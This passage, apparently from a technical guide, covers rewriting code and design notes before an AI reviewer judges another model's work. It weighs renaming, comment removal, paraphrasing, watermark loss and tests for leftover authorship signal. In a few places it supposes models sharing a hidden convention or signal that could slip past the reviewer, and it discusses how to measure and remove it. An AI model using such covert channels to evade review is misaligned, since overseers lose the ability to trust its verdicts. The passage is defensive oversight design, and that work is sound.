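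The loss on the first set was small partly because Zhang and colleagues had selected questions whose answers were in the code. On the second set, the models scored 0.56 to 0.68 even without access to the files, presumably because they had learned about these projects in training. They would not have learned in training why the invoice company's scanner leaves blank lines, so the loss on questions like those in the second set could be larger in a private project.

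Zhang and colleagues kept all the names in the code. Replacing them causes further problems. When Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) swapped local names for placeholders in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, models generally did worse at tasks such as matching code to a description. The largest models they tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so current models may be less affected. In an example from *When Names Disappear* (2025), a model could describe a program's purpose with the original names, but without them it could only describe the code line by line. Removing the names also made models worse at predicting what programs would output, although names don't affect the output.

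Shen and colleagues found that misleading names pull a model's answers toward what the names suggest, even when the code does something else. A reviewer could therefore judge misleadingly named code more accurately after normalization. For example, if B had called a variable `verified_total` without verifying anything, renaming it `v1` would remove the false claim.

Removing the reasons behind an instruction can also harm later maintenance. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) found that rewrites of instruction files in public repositories cut 75.4% of a file on average, but agents using the shorter files met the project's requirements 4.5 percentage points less often. When an agent shortened the files using comments that explained each instruction, the results were 6.7 points better than with the repositories' own rewrites. The company should therefore keep such explanations in any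 file that a later episode will edit.

These costs are a good reason to limit normalization to review. B has to edit the real parser, so it needs the real names and line numbers. C only has to judge the change. The review tool can keep a list matching `v1` to `running_total` so engineers can understand C's comments. The tool should also pass on any explanation from the provenance store that affects correctness, such as the note that the number format came from three American invoices.

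### New errors

A normalizer can have bugs. The first version of Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer missed some names, and a later one broke imports inside functions. They had to repeat 309 of 4,111 judgements after the first fix and 58 of 5,396 after the second.

Rules that are safe for short exercises can also fail in a real project. If another file calls `credit_total(lines=items)`, renaming the parameter to `v0` breaks the call. Some Python classes use type hints to define their fields, so removing the hints changes what the class does. Zhang and colleagues note that removing docstrings can break tests that read them. Even if nobody runs the rewritten copy, C may report these faults as B's mistakes.

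Errors are less predictable when a model does the rewriting. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder restyle the short solutions, and they had to discard 2% of the results because their outputs had changed. Prose is harder to check because it can't be run. In Laban and colleagues' experiment on repeated rewriting, even the three best models lost 3% to 6% of a document's content in the first two edits. Those edits were more demanding than a paraphrase, but dropping a single "not" from a design note could do more harm than leaving the note in a style familiar to the model.

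### Watermarks and the original file

Rewriting can also destroy the watermarks that providers put in their output. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) shows that just removing comments makes two leading code watermarks much harder to detect. Renaming and reformatting change how the code divides into tokens, which causes problems for detectors that depend on that division. *MATRIX* (2026) gives the example of a variable name that goes from two tokens to five.

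Newer watermarks use the structure of the code and survive such changes better. *RoCoMark* (2026) describes one that holds up well when variable names change. When models rewrote the marked code under the same instructions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash disrupted the watermark more than GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

This matters more than it did a year ago because project files are increasingly likely to contain watermarks. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the marking had begun by August. In October, OpenAI announced a watermark for text and code generated in the EU, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply with the EU's marking rule (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

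A defender can't easily keep the watermark while removing everything else. Salem and colleagues consider watermarking a form of implicit memory because it also puts information in ordinary output. If a watermark and an unwanted signal both depend on word choice, a rewrite that removes one will probably remove the other.

The company should therefore record provenance first and never overwrite the original. The review tool can save the file's hash, run any watermark detector it has access to, and then make a temporary copy for C. The copy needs a short record with the original's hash and the version of the tool that rewrote it. If C's verdict later looks wrong, an engineer can find out whether the problem came from B's code or from the rewriting.

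### Who should do the rewriting

A program with fixed rules is the best choice for rewriting code because it gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can test it and correct its mistakes. A model might remove more of the original style, but it could also fix a bug while rewriting the code, and C would then approve a version that differs from the company's actual code.

If a model has to paraphrase prose, it should come from a different family than both the writer and the reviewer. Barkhordar and Thapa cite research showing that paraphrasing makes the original author harder to identify but leaves traces of the paraphraser's style. If C's own model rewrote the notes, they would all reach C in a style it might favour. And if A and C shared a hidden convention, another copy of the same model might preserve the signal when paraphrasing.

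The evidence for using a separate model to do the rewriting is indirect. Mahbub and Feng got better results when a separate model replaced two words than when the judge paraphrased a whole answer, but the two tests also differed in how much of the answer was changed and whose answer it was. None of these experiments compared different paraphrasers on the same text while measuring the reviewer's accuracy.

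The paraphrasing model should have no tools, because a note may contain instructions from an outsider. Salem and colleagues point out that paraphrasing everything would be expensive because so much model-written text is in circulation. An engineer may be better at rewriting a short design note, since having to restate the comma rule in their own words might lead them to question whether it's true.

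### An acceptance test

Before C relies on rewritten files, the company should compare them with the originals on a sample of past work.

**Behaviour.** The engineer runs every test on both versions of the code and compares the results test by test, because a new failure and a new pass can leave the totals unchanged. Both versions should also process the same real invoices, including malformed ones. For a design note, the engineer lists the important facts, especially numbers, exceptions and negations, and checks each one in the paraphrase. A general similarity score is a poor substitute. Laban and colleagues found that such scores, including ratings by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in their purpose-built measures of content loss.

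**Recognition.** The engineer repeats the earlier single-item and pairwise tests on the rewritten files, including the comparison with simple rules, and reports how many pairs became identical. If the company is concerned about self-preference, the engineer also repeats the comparison between C and a model from another family to see whether the gap shrinks.

In later work, C reviews a set of changes with known results twice, once in their original form and once rewritten. A fall in recognition is of little use if C also misses more faults or rejects more correct changes. There may be little to gain when C has only one change to assess, because C already reviews in a new session, and GPT-5 judged its own patches almost perfectly under that arrangement. Rewriting is more promising when C has to choose between two solutions. If episodes like B will read paraphrased notes, they also need a paired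 trial that runs the same tasks with both versions of the notes.

If C does worse on normalized code, the engineer can try milder normalization, such as removing docstrings and comments but keeping the names. GPT-5's results suggest that documentation was its main cue, so this might have much of the same effect with less harm to C's performance.

**Remaining signal.** A trained classifier gives a rough minimum for the information about authorship that is left. Suppose the classifier sees one solution by each of two models, in random order, and picks out a particular model's solution with accuracy p. The code then carries at least this much of the one bit needed to identify it every time:

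```text
information ≥ 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

For GPT-5 and Grok, normalization reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 93.9%, so the minimum information fell from 0.93 bits to 0.67. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 65.4%, and the minimum fell from 0.91 bits to 0.07. The same normalizer worked far better on the second pair, so the company needs to measure its own models. A better classifier might find more information for either pair.

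The classifier can also check whether normalizing removes traces of what A had been told. If it could tell apart the two sets of files in the earlier test for a hidden channel, the engineer can normalize them, train the classifier again and see whether it still can. A score near chance would mean only that this classifier found no trace, and with 100 files it could easily miss a weak one.
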